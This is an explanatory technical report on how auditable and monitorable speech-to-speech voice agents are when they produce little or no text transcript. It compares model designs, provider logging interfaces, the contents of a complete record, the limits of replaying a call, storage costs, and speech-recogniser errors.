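# Transparency and monitoring of speech-to-speech AI agents without a text transcript

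## What is a speech-to-speech agent, and when does it leave no text?

A speech-to-speech agent is an AI system that takes spoken input and answers in speech. It may also operate software, such as a booking system, or pass work to other AI models. People use these agents through voice assistants, customer-service lines and the voice modes of chatbots. Older voice systems converted the caller's words to text, composed a written reply and read it aloud. Newer designs process sound directly, and some generate a spoken reply without producing any text.

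A missing transcript matters for oversight because most methods of supervising AI systems work on text. Logs store it, filters search it, and investigators start by reading the exchange to find out why a chatbot gave bad advice. Transparency, in the broad sense, is how much people outside a system can learn about how it works and what it does. Monitorability is how well an observer can predict or detect a system's relevant behaviour from the signals it exposes. Auditability is whether an outsider can later establish what the system heard, did and said, and test explanations for its behaviour.

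An agent can have one of these properties without the others. If an operator shows live captions to a supervisor and deletes them after the call, the agent is fairly easy to monitor but hard to audit. If the operator instead keeps a full recording that nobody plays until a complaint arrives, the reverse is true. A developer may also offer a kind of transparency by publishing a model's design and parameters, while the companies that deploy the model keep no record of any call.

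### One request, three designs

Suppose a patient rings a clinic and asks, "Can you move my Tuesday appointment to Thursday?", with a doubtful pause before "Thursday".

In a cascade, a speech recogniser turns the question into text, a text language model writes an answer, and a speech synthesiser reads it aloud. ChatGPT's original voice mode worked this way, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). The clinic, or the company that runs its agent, can keep a written record of the question, the answer and any command to the booking system simply by saving the text each model passes on. The record leaves out the pause, because the recogniser passes on only words. If the recogniser mistakes "Thursday" for "Tuesday", the record shows what the language model received, not what the patient said. Cascades are also slow. *Moshi* (Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues, 2024) puts their typical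 delay at several seconds, whereas people in conversation respond within a few hundred milliseconds.

A text-guided speech model does the whole job in one model, but generates text alongside or ahead of its speech. One example is GLM-4-Voice, a Chinese and English chatbot from the company Zhipu AI. The patient's question enters the model as sound, including the pause, and is never transcribed. *GLM-4-Voice* (Zeng, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes how the model then alternates between generating 13 text tokens (words or pieces of words) and 26 units of speech, so the answer exists as text shortly before it exists as sound. Anyone who runs the model on their own machines can save the text, including outside researchers, because Zhipu AI has released GLM-4-Voice openly. A clinic that rents a similar model through a provider's interface sees the text only if the provider passes it on, and the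 patient sees it only if the clinic shares it.

Textless generation removes this last written stage. The model goes from the sound of the question to the sound of the answer without generating text. The operator can record the call and save the model's internal sound units, but no one, including the developer, has a written answer to read. If the agent moves the appointment, the booking software would normally need a written command, so there may be a trace of that action even without a transcript of the conversation.

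### Speech tokens

A language model works on sequences of items from a fixed list. For text, the list holds words and word fragments. For sound, developers first train a compressor that turns audio into speech tokens. Each token is the number of an entry in a learned list called a codebook.

Mimi, the audio compressor that the French laboratory Kyutai built for its voice model Moshi, splits sound into 12.5 frames a second, each 80 milliseconds long. It describes each frame with eight numbers, each the index of one of 2,048 codebook entries. Each number takes 11 bits, so a frame takes 88 bits and a second of speech takes 1,100. The first number carries what researchers call semantic information, which in practice means the speech sounds that make up words. The other seven carry acoustic detail such as the speaker's voice and room noise.

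GLM-4-Voice and MOSS-Speech, a textless model described below, compress speech much more. They also use 12.5 frames a second, but with only one token per frame. Each token carries 14 bits, enough to choose among 16,384 entries, for a total of 175 bits a second. By comparison, Défossez and colleagues estimate that a second of spoken English takes three or four text tokens.

A log of these tokens is a list of numbers that no dictionary can translate into words, because training built the codebook by grouping similar stretches of sound, without assigning a word to any entry. Each token covers a fixed interval of 80 milliseconds, regardless of where syllables begin or end, so it usually captures part of a syllable or the transition between two. The same word can produce different tokens when another person says it, or when the same person says it faster.

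The tokens still contain the spoken words, though. In *MOSS-Speech*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) used 960 hours of read English to train a small language model to write out the words from token numbers alone. On clean recordings, its word error rate (substituted, missing and inserted words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript) was 7.9% with their own tokens, 6.6% with GLM-4-Voice's and 9.7% with Mimi's. An investigator with a token log and the right software could therefore recover most of what was said in a call, or turn the tokens back into sound and listen. Both methods depend on another model, which makes its own errors.

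### From no text to some text and back

The earliest systems of this kind were designed to work without text. *On Generative Spoken Language Modeling from Raw Audio* (Lakhotia et al., 2021) describes GSLM, a model trained on recordings with no transcripts or labels. An encoder converted speech into sequences of units, called pseudo-text, drawn from a set of 50, 100 or 200. A language model learned to continue these sequences, and a decoder turned the result into sound. One motive, described in Meta AI's *Textless NLP*, was to build language technology for languages that lack large collections of text.

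A year later, *AudioLM* (Borsos and colleagues, 2022) combined semantic tokens with acoustic ones, so that a model could continue speech in many voices and recording conditions rather than a single voice. These models produced fluent speech but answered few factual questions correctly. Défossez and colleagues report scores of 4% for GSLM and 7% for AudioLM on Llama Questions, a set of spoken factual questions. Zeng and colleagues attribute the weakness of such models to a lack of training data, because there is far less recorded speech to learn from than there is text on the internet.

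So developers brought text back. SpeechGPT, from 2023, wrote its whole answer as text before voicing it. It scored 21.6% on Llama Questions, but callers heard nothing until the written answer was complete. Moshi and GLM-4-Voice, both from 2024, shortened the wait by generating text and speech together, Moshi in parallel and GLM-4-Voice in alternating blocks. MOSS-Speech removed the text again in October 2025.

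### Moshi's text stream

Moshi is full duplex, meaning it can listen and speak at the same time, and it works in steps of 80 milliseconds. At each step, a large network processes the conversation so far and selects one text token. A smaller network then generates the eight Mimi tokens of Moshi's own voice (summarised in *RetroThinker*, 2026). Eight more tokens at each step represent the user's audio.

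Moshi's text stream, which Défossez and colleagues call the Inner Monologue, holds only the words that Moshi is pronouncing, not deliberation, despite the name. *STITCH* (Chiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about text-guided models in general and distinguishes such text from reasoning text, the unspoken text in which a model works out its answer.

A word usually takes fewer text tokens than sound frames, so the text stream needs filler to stay aligned with the sound. When a word begins, its text tokens enter the stream one per step, and a padding token then fills the steps until the next word. Another special token marks the step just before that word starts. In English conversation, about 65% of the stream is padding. During the first stage of training on audio, the developers randomly shifted text and sound against each other by up to 0.6 seconds in either direction.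 They then fixed the shift at zero, so a word's text starts in the same 80-millisecond step as its sound. Someone reading the stream live sees each word roughly as Moshi starts to say it. With GLM-4-Voice, the reader can see the words earlier, because the text for 26 speech tokens, which last about two seconds, is complete before they begin.

The shift also determines whether the text controls the sound or follows it. Kyutai used the same method to build a speech synthesiser by putting the text two seconds ahead of the sound, and putting the sound ahead produces a speech recogniser. At zero shift, the text token still comes first within each step, so it shapes the sound that follows. An operator can even make Moshi start talking immediately by forcing the token that ends the padding into the text stream.

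Défossez and colleagues left the user's words out of the Inner Monologue because transcribing them in real time would be difficult and an external recogniser would go against the aim of a single speech-to-speech model. A saved Inner Monologue is therefore a native transcript, meaning text of the conversation that the agent's own model produces, but it covers only the agent's side.

Moshi's developers also trained a version without the text, and it answered far fewer questions correctly, scoring 21.0% on Llama Questions compared with 62.3% for the version with text. Including the text requires one extra token per step, 17 instead of 16.

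### MOSS-Speech, a model that answers without text

Zhao and colleagues set out to close that gap without generating text. They first experimented on an earlier speech model with 28 layers, the successive stages of computation that process a language model's input. They gave the model the same passage as speech and as text and compared its hidden states, the lists of numbers that each represent one position of the input at one layer. For each stretch of speech, they measured how closely its hidden states matched those of the corresponding words, relative to those of other words in the passage.

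The similarity rose through the first 11 layers, fluctuated over the next 14 and fell in the last 3. Zhao and colleagues concluded that the model merges speech and text in its lower and middle layers and separates them again near the output, where it has to choose a specific next token. The evidence is thin, five passages in one model, but it gave them a design. (It also raises the possibility that someone could decode words from the middle of a speech model that never emits any.)

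MOSS-Speech starts from Qwen3-8B, a text language model with 36 layers. Speech and text share the first 32 layers, and then the model splits into two branches of four layers each, one predicting text tokens and the other speech tokens. When the model answers aloud, it does not generate text first.

The developers trained the model in two stages. They first froze everything inherited from the text model and trained only the new speech parts. They then trained the whole model, adding some pure text to preserve what it had learned from text. About 1.6 million of the roughly 3.9 million hours of audio were interleaved with text. The developers transcribed these recordings with a speech recogniser, cut them into pieces of three to six seconds, and presented some pieces as sound and others as text within one sequence. To continue such a sequence, the model has to connect the two forms. The freezing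 seems to have mattered more than the split. On a test of choosing the coherent ending to a spoken story, where guessing gives 50%, the split raised the score from 55.8% to 56.6%, and freezing raised it further to 63.1%.

MOSS-Speech operates without text, but its development relied on text. Its knowledge comes from a text model, its interleaved training data comes from transcripts, and its tokens come from a compressor whose encoder the developers trained only on speech recognition.

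The table shows the share of spoken questions that each model answered correctly in speech, according to Zhao and colleagues. They took the figures for SpeechGPT and Moshi from earlier papers.

| Model | Generates text while answering? | Llama Questions | TriviaQA | Web Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechGPT | Yes | 21.6% | 14.8% | 6.5% |
| Moshi, text stream removed | No | 21.0% | 7.3% | 9.2% |
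| Moshi | Yes | 62.3% | 22.8% | 26.6% |
| GLM-4-Voice | Yes | 65.7% | 43.2% | 38.3% |
| MOSS-Speech | No | 63.7% | 28.8% | 36.7% |

MOSS-Speech comes within about two points of GLM-4-Voice on two of the three question sets, but trails it by more than 14 points on TriviaQA, which asks for more obscure facts. It beats Moshi on all three, but the two start from different text models, so the comparison is only weak evidence about the effect of text guidance itself.

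A more controlled test suggests that text still helps a good deal. Chou, Zhou and Livescu (2026), in *Distilling Text LMs into Speech-to-Speech LMs by Matching Internal Text Predictions*, trained models of the same size on the same data and had them continue spoken prompts. They scored a transcript of each continuation by generative perplexity, which measures how improbable the transcript is under a separate text model (lower is better). The speech-only model scored 151.7, while a model that predicted each word as text just before voicing it scored 58.9. Interleaved training brought no improvement over speech alone when the model generated no text while speaking. The models had 0.6 billion parameters, compared with 8 billion for Qwen3-8B, and they continued speech rather than answering questions, so the result does not contradict MOSS-Speech, but it casts doubt on whether interleaving alone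 explains the scores in the table.

MOSS-Speech can also reply in text, and a system prompt (the standing instructions that an operator gives a model) selects the form. If an auditor asks for a written version of a spoken answer, the model produces it in a second run through its text branch, and the two answers may differ. The model answered 45.2% of spoken TriviaQA questions correctly in text and 28.8% in speech. So on many questions the written answer would be correct and the spoken one wrong, and an auditor who relied on the text would miss the error.

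### Why developers drop the text

Zhao and colleagues give two main reasons for removing text: it adds delay, and it limits expression, because laughter and hesitation have no natural written equivalent.

How much leaving out text reduces an agent's delay depends on the design used for comparison. The reduction is large compared with a cascade or with SpeechGPT, which writes a complete answer, but small compared with GLM-4-Voice. GLM-4-Voice generates 13 text tokens and 10 speech tokens before the caller hears anything, and a textless version would skip the 13 text tokens. Chiang and colleagues, who built their own system on GLM-4-Voice, generated about 80 tokens a second on a single high-end graphics processor. At that rate, 13 tokens take about a sixth of a second. Moshi has a delay of roughly 200 milliseconds in practice with its text stream running, so a voice agent can be fast and still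 produce text.

It is harder to judge whether text guidance limits expression. A cascade discards the caller's prosody (the pitch, stress, rhythm and tone of speech) before the language model receives anything. Text-guided models avoid this because they take in the sound itself. Chou and colleagues tested models with happy, sad and angry recordings of the same words, and found those with internal text about as sensitive to the emotion as those without it. On the output side, Zeng and colleagues report that GLM-4-Voice changes its emotion, intonation, speed and dialect when a user asks. Text guidance might still discourage a laugh that the text can't represent, as Zhao and colleagues argue. However, the advantage in sound that they measured is a score of 4.37 against 4.25 for GLM-4-Voice on an automatic estimate of speech quality, which does not test for laughter or hesitation.

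Present evidence therefore supports the case against cascades more strongly than the case for textless generation. This may not hold for languages with little written material, because the text that guides other models is scarce.

### Absent, withheld and added text

When a voice agent appears to leave no text, its model may not have generated any, as when MOSS-Speech answers in speech. In that case, no request, contract or court order can obtain the model's own text, and anyone who wants to know what it said has to work from the sound, the tokens or the model's internal states.

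Alternatively, the model generates text and the provider withholds it. A service built on a model like Moshi could send callers only the audio and delete the text stream as it went. The provider could reverse this decision by changing what it stores and who may see it. From outside, such a service looks the same as one whose model generates no text. OpenAI describes GPT-Live, the model behind ChatGPT's current voice mode, as full duplex and able to hand harder questions to a text model, but does not say in its announcement whether the voice model itself generates text as it speaks.

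Anyone with a recording can also produce an external transcript afterwards by running a separate speech recogniser on it. Researchers do this routinely. Chou and colleagues, for example, had to transcribe their models' speech with the recogniser Whisper before they could score it. Such a transcript can be accurate and very useful, but it played no part in producing the answer, whereas the text in a cascade is what the language model received and wrote. The two look the same on a screen, so a product that displays a transcript of every call may still run on a model that generated no text.

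## What record do today's voice agents leave, and what would a complete one contain?

A company that builds a phone agent often rents the voice model from a provider such as OpenAI. During a call, the company's software and the provider's servers exchange small messages called events, which carry sound, text, timings or commands. The company can save only what these events contain.

OpenAI offers two interfaces for such agents. The Realtime API normally works in turns, with the model answering after software detects that the caller has stopped speaking. Its latest model is GPT-Realtime-2.1, according to OpenAI's *New Realtime models on the API*. The other interface serves GPT-Live-1, the full-duplex model behind ChatGPT's voice mode. GPT-Live-1 passes tool use to a separate backend model. OpenAI opened it to developers in September 2026. Its successor, GPT-Live-1.1, followed on 19 November,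 according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 (*OpenAI開放GPT-Live-1.1語音模型 AI能邊聊天邊處理任務*, 2026).

The table compares OpenAI's GPT-Live-1 and GPT-Realtime-2.1 with the openly released GLM-4-Voice. The OpenAI entries are based on the company's documentation from October and November 2026, and the GLM-4-Voice entries on its 2024 paper. Google's Gemini Live, Amazon's Nova Sonic and xAI's voice agent have their own interfaces, which can't be inferred from OpenAI's.

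| System | Source of input transcript | Source of output text | Reasoning text | Tool calls | Timing events | Audio retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Live-1 (Oct–Nov 2026) | OpenAI's service; component not stated | OpenAI's service; component not stated | None described for the voice model | Written by the backend model, with arguments | Approximate times for text fragments; no end-of-reply event | Off by default; 30 days if the developer switches storage on |
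| GPT-Realtime-2.1 (Nov 2026) | Optional separate recogniser | Accompanies all audio; component not stated | Model can reason; access to the text not stated | Written by the voice model, with arguments and results | Start and end of the caller's speech; end of each generated reply | No stored sessions |
| GLM-4-Voice (2024) | None | The speaking model | None | Depends on the operator's software | Text precedes about two seconds of speech | Operator decides |

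According to OpenAI's *Managing GPT-Live sessions*, a developer who wants OpenAI to keep a recording of a GPT-Live call must request it before the call starts. The recording is a stereo file with the caller on the left channel and the agent on the right.

Separately, OpenAI generally keeps logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days to detect abuse of either interface. Approved customers can exclude their content from these logs through Zero Data Retention, which also disables stored GPT-Live sessions. A clinic that chooses this option to protect its patients has no OpenAI recording and needs to make its own.

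OpenAI describes both GPT-Realtime-2.1 and the preceding model as having adjustable reasoning effort, and *gpt-realtime-2*, the page for the preceding model, lists support for reasoning tokens. GPT-Realtime-2.1 can therefore work on an answer before speaking, but this doesn't establish that a developer can read that reasoning.

### Who writes GPT-Live-1's transcript?

GPT-Live-1 "natively provides ASR transcripts and response text" (ASR is automatic speech recognition), according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026). This could mean that the speaking model generates the text itself, as Moshi does for its own side of the conversation, or that OpenAI runs a recogniser next to the model and includes the output without extra set-up. Neither the announcement nor OpenAI's developer guides identify the component that produces the text, so it is unclear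 whether the transcript is native or external. The answer may differ between the caller's words and the agent's.

In OpenAI's Realtime API, a separate recogniser transcribes the caller's words. OpenAI warns developers in its *Realtime* reference to treat this transcript as a rough guide to what the model understood. The recogniser runs independently of the reply, so the transcript can arrive after the agent has answered.

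The reference doesn't specify the source of the agent's transcript. *gpt-realtime-1.5 leaks audio control tokens* (2026), a bug report on OpenAI's developer forum, describes an earlier Realtime model that mixed audio control markers into its text when a developer asked for text alone. With no speech to transcribe, the model must have written that text itself. One marker labels "audio text", which suggests that the model learned to write words to accompany its speech. This is weak evidence even for the Realtime models, since it comes from one user, and it does not settle the question for GPT-Live-1.

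When a transcript doesn't match what the agent did, it matters which model wrote the transcript. Suppose the clinic's transcript records the patient asking for Tuesday when she said Thursday. If the speaking model wrote it, the agent probably misheard her, but if a separate recogniser did, the agent may have understood her correctly.

Tool calls can help to tell these cases apart. In the Realtime API, the voice model itself writes the command to the booking system, so the day in that command is direct evidence of what the model took the patient to mean, whether or not the model understood correctly. In *Realtime model with Azure whisper STT*, a discussion among developers of Norwegian phone agents, one contributor suggested capturing phone numbers through tool calls. The team had already tried this with poor results, partly because the model kept returning to an earlier wrong guess.

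*Transcribing User Audio with a Separate Realtime Request* (OpenAI, 2025) describes another method. The developer asks the Realtime model to transcribe the caller's audio in a second request, which stays out of the conversation. This removes the mismatch between two different models, but the model may still interpret the audio differently in the second run than it did in the first.

With GPT-Live-1, the backend model writes the command, so the command is weaker evidence of what the voice model understood. OpenAI's *Migrate to GPT-Live* explains that the backend does not automatically receive the caller's audio. A wrong day could therefore come from the transcript, the voice model or the backend. What the company can check depends on who runs the backend.

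If OpenAI runs the backend, OpenAI's service supplies the conversation context. The company receives the backend's output and each tool call, but the events OpenAI forwards omit the backend's input. The company can therefore see that the backend chose Tuesday, but not the text it based that choice on.

If the company runs the backend, it receives a notice that GPT-Live-1 needs help, with an identifier and a time but no description of the task. The company's software has to work out the task from the transcript and its own records and write the request itself, so it can log the whole request. But because the transcript now affects what the agent does, a recognition error can lead directly to a wrong booking.

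### Can the transcript replace the sound in the model's context?

A model's context is the material it can use to generate its next piece of speech. If text replaces earlier audio in the context, the agent works from any transcription errors and loses the tone of the original speech.

To save tokens, the Realtime service "will automatically drop some audio tokens when a transcript is available", according to OpenAI's *Developer notes on the Realtime API*. The notes do not specify which tokens it drops or when. They also seem to conflict with OpenAI's reference, which states that the transcript attached to a caller's message does not go to the model.

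Both statements can be true if the service replaces only the agent's own earlier speech. The way the Realtime API handles interruptions supports this reading. When a caller cuts the agent off and the company's software shortens the reply, the server also deletes the reply's transcript. According to OpenAI's *Realtime* reference, the server does this to keep text the caller never heard out of the context. This would be unnecessary if the agent's transcript could never enter the context.

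So the report that the service drops audio tokens is accurate, and the transcript probably becomes part of the context, at least for some of the agent's speech. It is unclear whether this also happens to the caller's speech. One developer in the Norwegian discussion assumed it does, and worried that switching off OpenAI's transcription would fill the context faster. OpenAI wrote the notes for the first gpt-realtime model, and GPT-Realtime-2.1 may behave differently.

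GPT-Live-1 condenses its context differently. The context holds 128,000 tokens, including audio tokens that have no counterpart in the transcript. The service summarises older parts of the conversation in the background. When the context is more than 90% full, a fresh copy of the voice model takes over within the same call, with the original instructions and at most 8,192 tokens of history. That history contains recent messages and, if one is ready, a summary of the rest.

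More than 115,000 tokens can thus shrink to less than a tenth of that without the caller noticing. If the patient then refers to something from early in the call, the agent may have only a summary of it, or nothing. OpenAI's guide describes no event that gives the developer this summary, but it does describe regular reports of how full the context is. A sudden drop in that figure would show roughly when the context shrank.

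### What the caller actually heard

A server can generate speech faster than it plays, so part of a reply may still be waiting in the phone's or browser's queue when the caller interrupts. In OpenAI's Realtime API, the company's software can report where playback stopped. The server then cuts its copy of the audio at that point and deletes the reply's transcript. If the company saved the text as it arrived, its record includes words the caller never heard. OpenAI's copy no longer has any text for the reply, including the part that was played.

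Audio can also go missing without an interruption. In *Websocket realtime API randomly dropping audio packets*, a developer reported that about one reply in 20 lost its last fragments of audio, although the transcript was complete. In one example, the word "whiskers" appeared in the log but not in the audio.

GPT-Live-1 does not send an event when a spoken reply ends. A company can attach a second connection from its own server and receive copies of both sides of the audio from then on. According to OpenAI's *Control a GPT-Live session from your server*, the service copies the caller's audio before applying any mute, so the copy may include sound the model never processed. The copy of the agent's audio can contain gaps and does not show when the caller heard the speech, which only the software that plays the sound can log.

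Some companies will want to check each sentence before playing it. If a sentence fails the check and the company discards the audio, the sentence stays in the model's context. The agent may then refer to something the caller never heard, and the conversation will make little sense to someone who has only a recording of the caller's phone line.

The same problem affects legal notices. During a call, a company can instruct GPT-Live-1 to announce that the call is being recorded, but the service's acknowledgement shows only that it accepted the instruction. OpenAI tells developers to check the generated wording and its playback before they mark a notice as delivered, and recommends playing a prepared recording when the wording must be exact.

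### The contents of a complete record

A complete record would let an outsider reconstruct what reached the model, what the model produced, what other systems did, and what reached the caller. The table lists the items this record needs for an agent that runs on a rented model.

| Item | What it helps to establish | Who can save it |
|---|---|---|
| Caller's audio as the company sent it | What the caller said, and how | The company |
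| Caller's audio after noise reduction | Whether processing removed something before the model received it | The company, in the Realtime API |
| Agent's audio as generated and as played | What the agent produced and what the caller heard | The company, with a log from the audio player |
| Speech tokens in both directions | The exact units that the model received and chose | Only the provider |
| Text streams with their times and sources | Which words the service reported, and which component wrote them | The company; only the provider knows an undisclosed source |
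| Tool calls with arguments, results and approvals | What the agent did in other systems | The company for its own tools |
| Messages to and from other models | What the voice model asked for and received | The company in full if it runs the backend; otherwise in part |
| Interruptions, keypad presses and the reason the call ended | The order of events | The company |
| Instructions, including additions during the call | What the company told the agent to do | The company |
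| Summaries and deletions in the context | What the agent could still draw on | Only the provider, in full |
| Exact model version, sampling settings and random draws | Whether a later test uses the same system | The company for the model's name; the provider for the rest |

During a call, a GPT-Live developer can send the model new instructions, background facts, or information to say aloud. These additions are easy to overlook because the caller doesn't hear them directly and they aren't in either speaker's transcript. If the clinic's software sends the fact "Thursday is full", a recording will include the agent's refusal but not the message that caused it. OpenAI's service estimates when each addition enters the context, but OpenAI warns that the model may respond before it has used the whole message.

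Transcripts are more useful when the log includes confidence scores, because these help an investigator find doubtful passages. The Realtime API can return probabilities for transcribed words. According to OpenAI's *Realtime transcription*, the company's newer live recogniser, gpt-live-transcribe, provides no confidence scores, speaker labels or timestamps for individual words. A company that needs these details has to run another recogniser on the recording.

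When a company uses a voice model through a provider's interface, only the provider can save the model's internal data, such as its audio tokens and hidden states. OpenAI's interfaces deliver ordinary audio. A company could compress that audio into tokens with a public tool such as Mimi, but they would not be the tokens that OpenAI's model used. An auditor who needs the original tokens or the hidden states depends on the provider having kept them. An operator of GLM-4-Voice can save both itself.

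### Why replay may not reproduce a call

An investigator might rerun a call to see whether the agent repeats a mistake. A language model usually selects each token by a weighted random draw, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. With text models, developers often lower the temperature to make answers more repeatable. OpenAI found no way to make Realtime's audio replies deterministic by adjusting the temperature, and removed the setting from the current version of the interface.

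A small difference early in the rerun can make the rest of the recording useless. If the agent originally asked, "Which Thursday?" and now asks, "Morning or afternoon?", the patient's recorded answer no longer fits. With a full-duplex model, timing can also change the rerun, because a half-second network delay could place the patient's "yes" after a different question.

The closest thing to a replay for GPT-Live-1 is a fork, a new session that continues from a stored conversation with the same model, voice and original instructions. A company can fork one conversation many times, play the same next sentence each time, and count how often the agent makes the mistake. Forking cannot reproduce the original reply, but it can show whether the agent makes the mistake rarely or regularly.

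A fork starts where the stored session ended, so if the agent made an error four minutes into a ten-minute call, the company cannot fork from that moment. It would have to start a new session and supply the earlier conversation as text, without the sound. Testing a different startup prompt also requires a new session, because a fork inherits the original instructions. In either case, the company needs to restore its own systems to their state during the call. For example, if the agent offered the last free slot on Thursday, a fair test needs a calendar where that is again the only free slot that day.

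The opportunity is also temporary. OpenAI makes stored recordings available for 30 days, and GPT-Live-1's successor appeared only ten weeks after GPT-Live-1 opened to developers. Transcription models change too, and OpenAI has announced that it will shut down whisper-1, one of the recognisers available in the Realtime API, on 26 February 2027.

An operator that runs an open model can avoid much of this by saving the model, its exact input and the tokens it generated. Running the saved input and tokens back through the model recalculates its hidden states and the probabilities at each step without new random draws, so an investigator can examine the original conversation. Tiny numerical differences between machines may remain.

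### Storage for a ten-minute call

OpenAI's *Connect a server to GPT-Live* specifies a default audio format of 24,000 samples a second, each 16 bits (two bytes) long. At that rate, one channel of a ten-minute call takes 24,000 × 2 × 600 bytes, or 28.8 MB, and separate channels for the caller and the agent take 57.6 MB. The interface also accepts a common telephone format with 8,000 one-byte samples a second, which takes 4.8 MB a channel for the same call.

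Speech tokens take far less space. Ten minutes of speech takes 82.5 kB in Mimi's tokens, at 1,100 bits a second, and about 13 kB in MOSS-Speech's, at 175 bits a second. A 1,500-word transcript takes about 9 kB, assuming an average of six bytes per word, including the space.

| Record | Size for ten minutes | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| 24 kHz, 16-bit audio | 28.8 MB a channel | Very little of the sound, but it doesn't show how the model processed it |
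| Telephone audio | 4.8 MB a channel | Higher frequencies and some fine detail |
| Mimi tokens | 82.5 kB a channel | Some detail of the voice and background |
| MOSS-Speech tokens | About 13 kB a channel | More of the voice and background |
| Plain transcript | About 9 kB for both speakers | Tone, pauses, overlaps, background sound and any misrecognised words |

A plain transcript is small partly because it has no timings. OpenAI's example of a GPT-Live transcript event uses about 120 bytes to hold two words, a label, an identifier, a start time and an end time. At that rate, the events for 1,500 words would take roughly 90 kB, slightly more than one channel of Mimi tokens. A developer could store the same details more compactly, but should keep the times, because without them nobody can tell whether the patient said "yes" before or after the agent proposed Thursday.

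Which record is most faithful depends on the question. An investigator who wants to know whether the patient sounded doubtful should listen to the original audio, because compression may have altered the sound. The Mimi tokens are better evidence of what reached Moshi, because they are the model's input. If compression removed a faint word, the recording would still contain it, although the model had no chance to respond to it. Keeping both records allows an investigator to find such a loss.

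Tokens also become useless if the operator loses the matching decoder, because another compressor's codebook assigns different sounds to the same numbers. The operator therefore has to archive the decoder with the log.

For a clinic with 1,000 ten-minute calls a day, two-channel audio takes about 21 terabytes of storage a year, while Mimi tokens for both channels take about 60 gigabytes. Storing tokens instead of audio does not remove the privacy problem, because anyone with the decoder can turn them back into sound. A clinic that deletes its recordings to protect patients but keeps the tokens still has the calls in a form that can be played back, whatever retention period or consent the law requires.

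## How far can a transcript of the call be trusted?

Before relying on a transcript of the clinic's call, an investigator needs to know whether it matches the audio, whether it matches how the model interpreted the audio, and whether the agent's text matches the speech the patient heard. For example, the log may contain "Thursday at ten" when the agent said "Thursday at two".

An external transcript can record the caller's words accurately but still be a poor record of what the model understood. A native transcript will probably repeat whatever the model misheard, so the log will look consistent with a wrong booking. An investigator who has both can at least see where they disagree and play the recording at that point.

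### Errors in the caller's words

Speech recognisers are much more accurate in some languages than in others. *Lost in Speech* (2026) measured this with synthetic voices reading English, Russian and Kazakh texts, using the most accurate recogniser available for each language. The word error rate was 7.3% for English, 9.1% for Russian and 34.0% for Kazakh. At these rates, the transcript of a 1,500-word call would contain about 110 errors in English and more than 500 in Kazakh.

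Some of these errors came from the synthetic voices. One voice pronounced the place name Oskemen as "Askemin", and the recogniser spelled it as it sounded, which counted as an error. The choice of recogniser also mattered. On the same Kazakh audio, a model adapted to the language made just over half as many errors as Whisper, the general-purpose recogniser.

Averages also obscure which voices are hard to transcribe. *MINT-Bench* (2026), a test for speech synthesisers, uses a recogniser to check that a synthetic voice spoke the right words. It skips this check for accented speech and for speech with stumbles, a disordered voice or nonverbal sounds, because the recogniser may fail even when the synthesiser produced the speech correctly. Some of a clinic's callers will speak in these ways, and their transcripts need the most caution.

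A recogniser can also produce fluent text for words that nobody spoke, which researchers call hallucination. In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) studied this and related errors in Whisper and Qwen2-Audio, which joins Whisper's audio-processing half to a larger language model. Earlier studies they cite found that Whisper produced grammatical sentences for recordings without speech. Whisper can also get stuck in a loop. When a speaker said "hey" ten times, it wrote the word hundreds of times. Loops also occurred when speakers switched languages and when the audio was noisy or broken up. Invented sentences are harder for a reader to notice than loops because they look like the rest of the log.

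Recognisers also tend to replace an unexpected word with a likelier one. Glazer and colleagues made 700 synthetic recordings in which the speaker says something unusual that sounds like what a listener would expect, such as "white lice" instead of "white rice". Whisper wrote the expected word in 153 recordings (22%) and Qwen2-Audio in 251 (36%). The sentences were designed to cause this error, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary calls. However, investigations often concern unusual calls, where the transcript may make a strange remark look normal.

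### Inspecting a recogniser from the inside

Whisper has a 32-layer encoder, which turns the audio into hidden states, and a 32-layer decoder, which uses them to write the text one token at a time. Glazer and colleagues asked whether these hidden states contain signs of an error that is not visible in the finished text.

They mainly used linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a label from a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state, with the weights learned in training. They trained the probes on the decoder's hidden states at the end of each transcript to distinguish error-free transcripts from those with the highest word error rates. At layer 22, a probe did this with 93.4% accuracy on read audiobooks and 88.1% on Common Voice, another public speech collection. The best results for Qwen2-Audio were 70.2% and 83.6%.

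Glazer and colleagues describe this as detecting hallucinations, but they chose the bad transcripts by word error rate, which also counts ordinary mishearings. They also left out the transcripts between the two extremes. A real log contains many transcripts with one or two wrong words, which would probably be harder for a probe to classify.

The researchers tested invented text more directly in a separate experiment with 400 recordings of speech and 400 of music, noise and other sounds, concentrating on sounds that Whisper had transcribed as coherent words. Probes on decoder layers 10 to 28 separated speech from non-speech without error. Whisper's hidden states therefore contained the information that nobody was speaking, even though the model wrote a sentence. An operator that runs its own copy of Whisper could use such a probe to mark suspicious lines in a log, but one that rents a recogniser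 would need the provider to offer the feature.

A probe shows that information is present, but not what causes an error. To find causes, Glazer and colleagues used patching, which replaces one component's output with output recorded while the model processed a different sound. For the "white lice" errors, they used output recorded on white noise. Replacing a single component's output restored the word the speaker had said in 136 of Whisper's 153 errors, and in 130 of them a component in the encoder was enough. Researchers had generally assumed that the encoder handles sound and the decoder handles expectations about meaning. The result suggests that Whisper's expectations affect the transcript before the model outputs a word. This doesn't provide a way to correct transcripts, because the researchers already knew the right word and could check which replacement restored it.

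The loops had a more specific cause in the decoder's cross-attention, the part that draws on the encoder's hidden states while writing. The researchers patched it on 102 English and Japanese recordings that tended to trigger loops. Patching it in layer 23 stopped 76% of the loops, and layer 18 accounted for another 13%. Changing a single unit in layer 18, one of 640 such units in the decoder, reduced repetition by 78%.

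Glazer and colleagues also skipped the last encoder layers, so the decoder had to work from unfinished hidden states. In one recording, a speaker says, "Yes, I need repose", and goes on to describe an upsetting day. From layer 26, Whisper wrote, "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom." Qwen2-Audio wrote "Kids are talking by the door" at some point for 390 of 400 recordings, whatever their language, probably because it had memorised the phrase from a collection of emotional speech. Recognisers aren't run this way in practice, but the experiment shows that these models produce plausible continuations and memorised phrases when they have too little evidence.

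### What the model took the caller to mean

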